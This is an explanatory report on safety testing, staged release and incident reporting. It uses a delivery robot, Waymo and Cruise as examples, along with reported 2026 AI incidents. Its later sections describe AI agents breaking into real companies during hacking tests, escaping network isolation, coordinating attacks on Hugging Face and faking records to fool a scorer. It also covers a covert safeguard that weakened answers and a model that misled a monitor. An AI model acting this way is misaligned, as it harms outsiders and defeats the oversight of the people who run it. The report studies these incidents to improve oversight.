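Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes about two weeks of review with the government, Amazon and others before the model returned. The bypass casts doubt on Anthropic's confidence three days earlier, though it doesn't prove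 that anyone could have used it for a serious attack, since honest defenders also look for vulnerabilities.

Another safeguard made Fable 5 give less effective help, without telling the user, when it detected an attempt to develop advanced language models. Anthropic said this was to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Within days Anthropic apologised and said it would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred no restriction on this work.

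One advantage of a hidden safeguard is that an attacker can't easily tell when a new trick has worked. But filters make mistakes, and the delivery company's figures show that most of the people a filter flags can be honest. An honest engineer may unknowingly build on a deliberately weakened answer, whereas after a refusal they could look for help elsewhere.

### Why developers cannot recall open weights

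Anthropic could change Fable 5's safeguards after release because people used the model through a service that Anthropic controlled. But downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working after the original is deleted from a website, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer can strengthen them when users find a way round | Users can remove them with further training |
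| Filters | The developer can check every request | Users can run the model without them |
| Identity checks and tiered access | The developer can close an account | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Technical limits | The developer can cap the number of requests | Users' hardware sets the only cap |

The strongest remaining protection is any limit the developer placed on the model's abilities before publishing it, such as by leaving detailed material on dangerous viruses out of its training data. Someone with the right material and enough computing power can still undo this by training the model further.

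Before publishing the files, developers can still give defenders early access, as Anthropic did. If someone discovers a serious danger afterwards, developers can warn people, but they can't get the files back.

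## Testing a system and deciding whether to release it

The delivery company has chosen safeguards that ought to make its robot safe, but it needs evidence that they work before it puts 1,000 robots on the pavement. A trial of some robots in which nobody gets hurt proves less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trip has the same small chance, p, of causing a serious injury, and that no trip affects another. The chance of completing n trips without an injury is then:

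(1 − p)ⁿ

The company wants to rule out any p so high that its clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trips with no injuries, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true injury rate is below about 3/n per trip. This means that a robot with a higher injury rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n trips without an injury, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

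Suppose the company wants to show that its robots cause less than one serious injury per million trips. It would need 3 million trips without a serious injury. The full fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and would take 300 days, but the company would have to release the robot first. A pilot of 50 robots makes 500 trips a day and would take more than 16 years.

A more realistic pilot might last a month. If it completed 15,000 trips without an injury, that would show only that the rate of serious injuries is below about one in 5,000 trips, which could still mean as many as 730 a year across the fleet. The company could truthfully advertise "no injuries in 15,000 deliveries" even if the robot were too dangerous to release.

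A robot that meets the safety target can also fail the test. If its true rate is one injury in 10 million trips, ten times better than the target, it still has a 26% chance of injuring somebody during 3 million trips. After one injury, the company would need about 4.7 million trips in total to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that the test trips resemble later ones. A summer pilot in a flat town provides little evidence about winter in a hilly one. A software update can also change the injury rate, so strictly the count should restart after each update, unless the engineers can show that the update doesn't affect safety.

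Counting near misses can shorten the testing because they happen more often than injuries. If one near miss in 100 leads to a serious injury, the company only has to show that near misses happen on fewer than one trip in 10,000. That takes 30,000 trips without a near miss, or 60 days for the pilot. But the company has to know the ratio of near misses to injuries, and a new kind of robot has no history from which to calculate it.

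### Driverless cars and Waymo's record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to wait for nearly a hundred deaths.

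Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost reached the first of those distances. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 208 people over that distance. An 82% drop from a number that large is very unlikely to be chance. The result also comes from ordinary streets with paying passengers, so it doesn't depend on a test track resembling a city.

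It doesn't settle the question of deaths. At the human rate, only about three people would die over 270 million miles, and the 275-million-mile figure applies only to a record with no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate includes people killed in crashes that someone else caused, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes on both sides. Even a single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

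The comparison also depends on Waymo's estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same streets, which is difficult to make because people don't report every minor crash, whereas a driverless car records them all. An average over past miles also may not apply to new conditions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. The 270 million mostly uneventful miles had not shown how the cars would behave there, though Waymo said nobody was hurt.

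### Why red teaming gives no failure rate

The rule of three works for accidents because the conditions on each trip are a matter of chance, whereas an attacker chooses them. The delivery company might hire four people to spend two weeks trying to steal from its robots, and all 1,000 attempts might fail. It still couldn't conclude that fewer than three thieves in 1,000 will succeed, because the next thief may try something the testers never considered.

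Red teaming can reveal weaknesses to repair and give some idea of how much effort an attack requires. For example, it is useful to know that two experienced testers with a workshop key needed nine days, especially if last year's team needed an afternoon. A report of only "no critical findings" is much less useful, because the reader can't tell whether the testers were skilled, how long they worked or what access they had.

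Testers should work from the threat model. One tester might start with a technician's login, and another with an old account shared with a former partner. Even careful testing can miss something that outsiders find quickly. For example, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

### A safety case for the delivery robot

Since no single test is enough, designers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which links each claim to the test or calculation that supports it. Suppose the company's main claim is that its robots will cause less than one serious injury per million trips. Part of the case might look like this, with illustrative figures:

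| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions on the pavement rarely cause serious injury | The motor cannot exceed 6 km/h, and impact tests on dummies gave good results | A frail person might fall and break a hip |
| The robot enters the road only when the gap in traffic is large enough | The software made no mistakes in 20,000 crossings of a test road | It could still be wrong once in 6,700 crossings |
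| If the signal drops halfway across, the robot leaves the road safely | It did so in all 500 tests | It could still fail once in 167 times |
| Nobody can take over the fleet | A two-week red-team exercise found no way in | An attacker may know something the testers did not |

The evidence about lost signals may be sufficient, even though it seems limited. The fleet makes about 14.6 million road crossings a year and loses the signal on about 15 of them. Even at the highest failure rate consistent with the test results, a robot would fail to leave the road safely about once every 11 years.

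The 20,000 clean crossings are more impressive but much less adequate, because the software has to judge the traffic on every crossing. One mistake in 6,700 would send robots into unsafe gaps about 2,200 times a year. Most drivers would brake or swerve in time, but the company could hardly rely on that in its safety case.

A remote operator also has to approve each of the robot's crossings. If the operator were as reliable as the software, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one crossing in 44 million, or one every three years. But the operator sees the road through the robot's own camera, so low sun or a dirty lens could hide the same car from both of them. This is the weakest part of the case. A radar would provide a second source of evidence, and the team should then test the camera and radar together in glare, heavy rain and mud.

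Developers have begun to write similar arguments about AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's wishes. Anthropic published the argument with an internal review and an independent one by METR, which evaluates AI models.

When Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to weigh that evidence, but it means that part of the case for releasing the model relied on evidence that was only available after release.

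### Releasing in stages

The delivery company has the same difficulty, since only a large fleet can make 3 million trips in a reasonable time. It can limit the danger by growing slowly. Fifty robots might run for 60 days and make 30,000 trips. If nobody is seriously hurt, the company can be confident that the rate of serious injury is below one in 10,000 trips. It could then run 200 robots for 150 days, and another 300,000 trips without a serious injury would lower that bound to one in 100,000. The rest of the evidence would have to come from the full fleet.

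Managers should decide before testing starts what would make them stop, because after six months of spending they will be tempted to explain away a bad result. They might agree that if one robot enters an unsafe gap, all crossings halt until the engineers find the cause. Somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date should have the authority to enforce that decision.

A staged release also uses the public as test subjects. Pedestrians have little choice about meeting a delivery robot, although customers can decline to use one. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test when one of its cars killed her in 2018. A company testing delivery robots therefore owes bystanders more protection during the trial than it expects them to need afterwards, such as a member of staff walking behind each robot for the first few weeks.

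### Claude's break-ins during security tests

Tests of AI agents can also harm people who don't know the tests are happening. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth in records that the first search had missed.

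All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers use these exercises before release to learn how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure what the model could do without them.

That made the test network's isolation the main protection for outsiders, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the network connected to the internet. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the text.

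| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic missed the case in its first search |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real and continued, in four separate runs |
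| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it | The repository removed the software in less than an hour, but the model had used a security company's credentials to reach its database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The two companies that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the attacks. The earliest attack was in January, months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally its automated reviews covered only a sample of the records after the tests.

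The models themselves had shown milder warning signs. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic noted two findings it had already published: Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' passwords, and Claude Fable 5 had convinced itself to fix prices in a simulated business. But the company had never tested a model in an exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution, so its checks before release did not predict how far a model would go in one.

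The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute could not close the network because internet access was part of the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It tested the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. Like Anthropic, OpenAI turned off the usual filters to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says in its August report that the agents also ran without the instructions and the automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial products.

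OpenAI had tried to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents all shared a service for installing software, which OpenAI had not expected them to use for anything else. They found a way to leave messages for one another there, then used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

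Many of the agents had been given exercises that nobody could solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer by the permitted method, and they spent much of their effort trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never installed.

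Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored stolen material in someone's account on another platform. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

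| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and other cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and staff found signs that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed security tests on 7 July |
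| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Another alarm pointed to ExploitGym | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in the next day |

Staff had some reason to treat the early alarms as minor, because a program for testing hacking skills will produce activity that looks like hacking. But by 5 July the activity had spread to a service outside the exercise, so that explanation was no longer good enough. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the agents were working together. The agents found another flaw within days.

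### Operational failure or misaligned model

These incidents can be read as operational mistakes by the developers, such as leaving a network open, with the models doing roughly what a hacking exercise requires. They can also be read as misalignment, meaning that the models acted against their developers' intentions in ways that a better-trained model would not.

Anthropic first leaned towards an operational explanation, arguing in July that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had "arguably reasonably" treated real companies as part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still places the fault mainly in the supply chain for tests, since one partner had built all four exercises.

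By September Anthropic had changed its mind, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

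Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however let them continue. The degree varied. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. The research model's decision to stop may have been lucky, since it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the scene was simulated.

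Misalignment is an even more plausible explanation in OpenAI's case. The agents were told the only flaw they could use, and their written reasoning shows they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. Many also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. At least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small faked entries. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own cases.

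The test conditions also mattered. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the models for similar cheating. In early experiments after the incident, giving a model the instructions and software used in a commercial product cut its tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the previous level. The unsolvable exercises were also a fault in the test, though their designers had not intended any to be impossible.

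Both readings are partly right. Anthropic is probably correct that a properly closed network would have prevented its four incidents, so anyone planning the next test should fix the network first. A company deciding whether to release a model has more reason to worry about how the model behaves. The company can close a test network, but its customers will connect the model to the internet, give it impossible tasks by mistake and describe their systems wrongly.

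Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse in tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The tests could not distinguish a small difference from none, so their results were only weak evidence that the exercises didn't matter.

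### Changes to testing

Both companies stopped the tests involved and changed how they run new ones. OpenAI also shut down the research model and restricted access to its files.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular did not know the network was open | Outside partners must check the isolation before every test |
| The instructions said there was no internet access but set no limits | Instructions must list the permitted targets and actions, and tell the model what not to do |
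| Some exercises had no solution | Partners should confirm that an exercise can be solved |
| Staff reviewed a sample of records afterwards | Monitors watch tests as they run, stop suspicious ones and alert a person |
| OpenAI's agents escaped through one shared service | High-risk tests run behind two separate layers of network controls |
| OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue | Staff are expected to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false |

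The changes to instructions take almost no effort. Checking that an exercise has a solution may be harder, because an expert can need a long time to determine whether a software flaw can be exploited, and the test is often meant to find that out.

The new monitors also have limits, although OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had claimed in its written reasoning that everything was simulated, and this misled the monitor too. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and results, the share it flagged rose to about 50%.

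Anthropic tightened its rules again in October, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending a false tip to the police.

### Who checks the developers

METR does much of the outside checking, but the companies largely decide what it can see and publish. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though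 that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that it might have made errors or even misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praise OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that a company with so much at stake chose its own investigators. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for the analysis.

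Without their work, the public would know much less. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them more records when they said the first set was incomplete. The additional records substantially changed their understanding of the attack.

Anthropic's agreement with METR for its own incidents is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. Other recent checks have come with tighter limits:

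- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing.
- Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved.
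- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR much more internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the material could help other developers move faster.

Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the investigator, who depends on the company for access. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. An AI company whose tests have harmed outsiders should not be able to choose its investigator, just as aircraft makers don't choose who investigates a crash.

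## Watching, reporting and correcting after release

If the delivery robot has a fault that injures someone once in a million trips, the fault will almost certainly not appear in a month's pilot, but it will injure someone about every 100 days once the full fleet is running. Engineers will therefore discover some of the rarest failures only after bystanders have encountered them.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also points out that tests before release do not account for users who later train a model further or connect it to new tools. Some harm is also hard to see in a single case. The paper gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires a company's staff. Each rejection might look reasonable, and a bias might become clear only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Deliberate misuse takes time to appear too, because people have to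 discover what works.

### From a near miss to a changed design

In the invented fleet's first autumn, a robot slides on wet leaves at a lowered kerb and rolls into the road. A cyclist swerves round it and rides on unhurt. The company should then go through seven steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | What the company does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The robot saves its pictures, wheel speeds and commands from the minute before the slide | It overwrites them the same night |
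| Detect | Software notices that the robot moved while its wheels were locked | Nobody reads the alert, because nothing was hit |
| Stop | A manager closes steep kerbs under trees to every robot | The manager needs a director's permission on a Friday evening |
| Tell those affected | Staff contact the cyclist and the council | They wait until they have a full explanation |
| Report | The company gives the regulator all the facts | Someone leaves out the embarrassing ones |
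| Fix | Engineers slow the robot at steep kerbs and test it on wet leaves | They test it on a dry day |
| Revise | The team adds wet leaves to the hazard list, and a prankster who greases a kerb to the misuse list | The lists stay as they were on launch day |

The company can estimate how many slides will happen before it acts. If robots slide once in 50,000 trips, the fleet has a slide every five days, so there will be about two if the company closes the kerbs within ten days and 16 if it takes 80. Managers can order a temporary closure on much weaker evidence than they would need to redesign the brakes, because they can reverse the closure the next morning.

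Software can sometimes stop an AI agent without waiting for a person. The live monitor that Anthropic added after its models' break-ins blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping a robot this way would be dangerous if it were halfway across a road.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, and its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi was designed to pull over after a side collision, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it did so. She survived with serious injuries.

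The next morning Cruise met state and federal officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives planned to show a video of the whole event and let officials draw their own conclusions. Connection problems seem to have disrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

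California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless service across the country two days later. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

The penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits harmed the company far more than these payments did. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding, so Cruise's omissions were probably only one reason the business ended.

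Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. That explanation is believable, and it should worry other companies more than a conspiracy would, because the same thing could happen where nobody intends to deceive. Cruise also had much to gain from being candid, since another driver had caused the first collision and fled, and engineers could correct the software's mistake.

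### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026, the selected pages included a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

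The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials then met the company's representatives. The department said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. It called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

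Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. A White House statement dates the discovery of this group of incidents to late September, so the tip went unnoticed for roughly ten weeks, and Anthropic then took another week or two to tell the police. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests and begun a large search of its test records on 23 July, five days after the tip. But it was searching for break-ins during hacking exercises, and this was an exercise in using web pages. Someone revising the hazard list in July could have asked which other tests let a model act on real websites.

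Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. That is fair for this case, partly because the tip was labeled as spam. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or sent them to an innocent person's door.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works round a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The Philadelphia case doesn't fit that description very well, since the model was performing the kind of task it had been given on live pages, and the published accounts mention no restriction that it had to get round. Letting the model fill in forms but not send them would have removed the hazard. Suspending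 internet access also stops it from sending them, so the suspension is a better safeguard than the new training, at least until the company reconnects its tests.

### Waymo's freeway ban and recalls

Waymo's correction was still under way at the end of November 2026. California had barred its cars from freeways on 11 November over the incidents at a construction closure, where one car had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune.

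The nationwide pause was sensible because the same software would have the same limitations at a closed road in Arizona. Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. That is also defensible, because the cars have a low rate of injury crashes and many of those passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers. But this was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year, which is less encouraging. Either the company restarted too early after the first, or freeways keep producing situations it has not prepared for.

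Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet. A recall of a driverless car often means a software update rather than a trip to a garage. Announcing a recall before the repair is ready looks bad, but it tells the regulator and the public about the defect while they can still take precautions. Until the repair is ready, the company has to limit the danger another way, such as by keeping the cars off certain roads.

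The update also has to work. In 2025 Waymo changed its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The city's school district reported at least five more violations after the change. A company should therefore decide before releasing a fix what results would show that it worked, and keep counting cases of the old failure for some months afterwards.

### Legal duties to report

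Several laws now require companies to report what goes wrong, or to let someone else check.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | How fast | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
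| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose systemic risk | Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Report serious incidents | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and the gravest disruptions | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
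| US crash reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Report crashes | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for many others | Since 2021, with looser deadlines since June 2025 |

Fines under California's SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. New York's law sets the same maximum for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In the EU, providers of general-purpose models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that fails to report a crash to NHTSA can owe almost $28,000 a day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers.

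Much of what has gone wrong so far would fall outside the AI laws. SB 53 counts four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's files that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The false tip was none of these kinds of incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody either, so it would qualify only if the agents' faked records counted as deception that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

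The deadlines also generally start when a company learns of an incident. Under a 72-hour rule, the ten weeks in which Anthropic didn't know about the tip would not have counted toward the deadline, and a company that seldom checks its records would miss few deadlines. An audit could help if the auditor asks how long past incidents went unnoticed. Crash reporting has less of this problem because a crash usually leaves a damaged car and a witness.

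Short deadlines do little to make companies report honestly. When Cruise filed its report, companies had one day to report a serious crash to the federal government, and Cruise met that deadline but left out the most important fact. A good rule would require a brief report quickly and a full one later, with much heavier penalties for knowingly leaving out a fact than for making an early mistake.

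### The White House warning

On 9 October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. The announcement came after Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip and also told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

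The demand applies to every AI company and, read literally, to incidents of any severity, including the tip and the visa forms. But Curi and colleagues note that the Force did not define an incident or name a penalty. It calls reporting "not optional" and refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, which is a weaker basis than a statute. Even a careful company can hardly report every odd action by every model, and without a definition, a careless one will decide that nothing it saw was an incident.

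The Force started work a week later with a 120-day deadline, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. AI regulators would need comparable exclusions, or companies could avoid penalties for recklessness by reporting it.

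### Tracing an agent to its owner

Anthropic found the false tip in its own records, but a victim who has only a strange message or a flood of requests usually can't tell whose agent is responsible. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source.

Chocron and colleagues propose a method for agents that run on a company's hosted model. Suppose an agent is harassing a woman by email:

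1. She reports it to an authorised body, such as the police or the email provider's abuse team.
2. That body sends the agent a reply containing a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number. This is called a canary.
3. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the string enters the model company's logs.
4. The body gives the company the string and a narrow period to search.
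5. The company finds the session and the account behind it, and can then warn the owner or shut the agent down.

A harasser who expects this can have a program reword every message before the model reads it, which would remove the reference number. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning of the text, for example in an unusual combination of topic and tone. The agent needs that information to answer sensibly, so an owner who strips it out also makes the agent's answers worse.

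One such trait would match many innocent conversations, so the method combines several. Suppose that a million sessions fall within the search period and that each trait appears in a tenth of them by chance. Three traits together would match 1,000 innocent sessions, six would match one, and nine would probably match none. This works only if the traits are independent. A sad tone and a story about illness, for instance, often occur together, so they would narrow the search much less than two unrelated traits.

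The method needs no cooperation from the agent's owner. In tests on real agents, exact strings identified the right session almost every time when the owner was not trying to hide. Signals based on meaning still worked when owners filtered or reworded them, and the search was fast enough for a large company's logs.

But it doesn't cover people who run a model on their own computers, and it works only if the agent is still reading what the victim sends. The account it leads to may belong to someone other than the person responsible. Tracing the activist who attacked European political parties with stolen access keys, for example, would have led to Anthropic's customers. Someone also has to notice the harm first, and the Philadelphia police did not.

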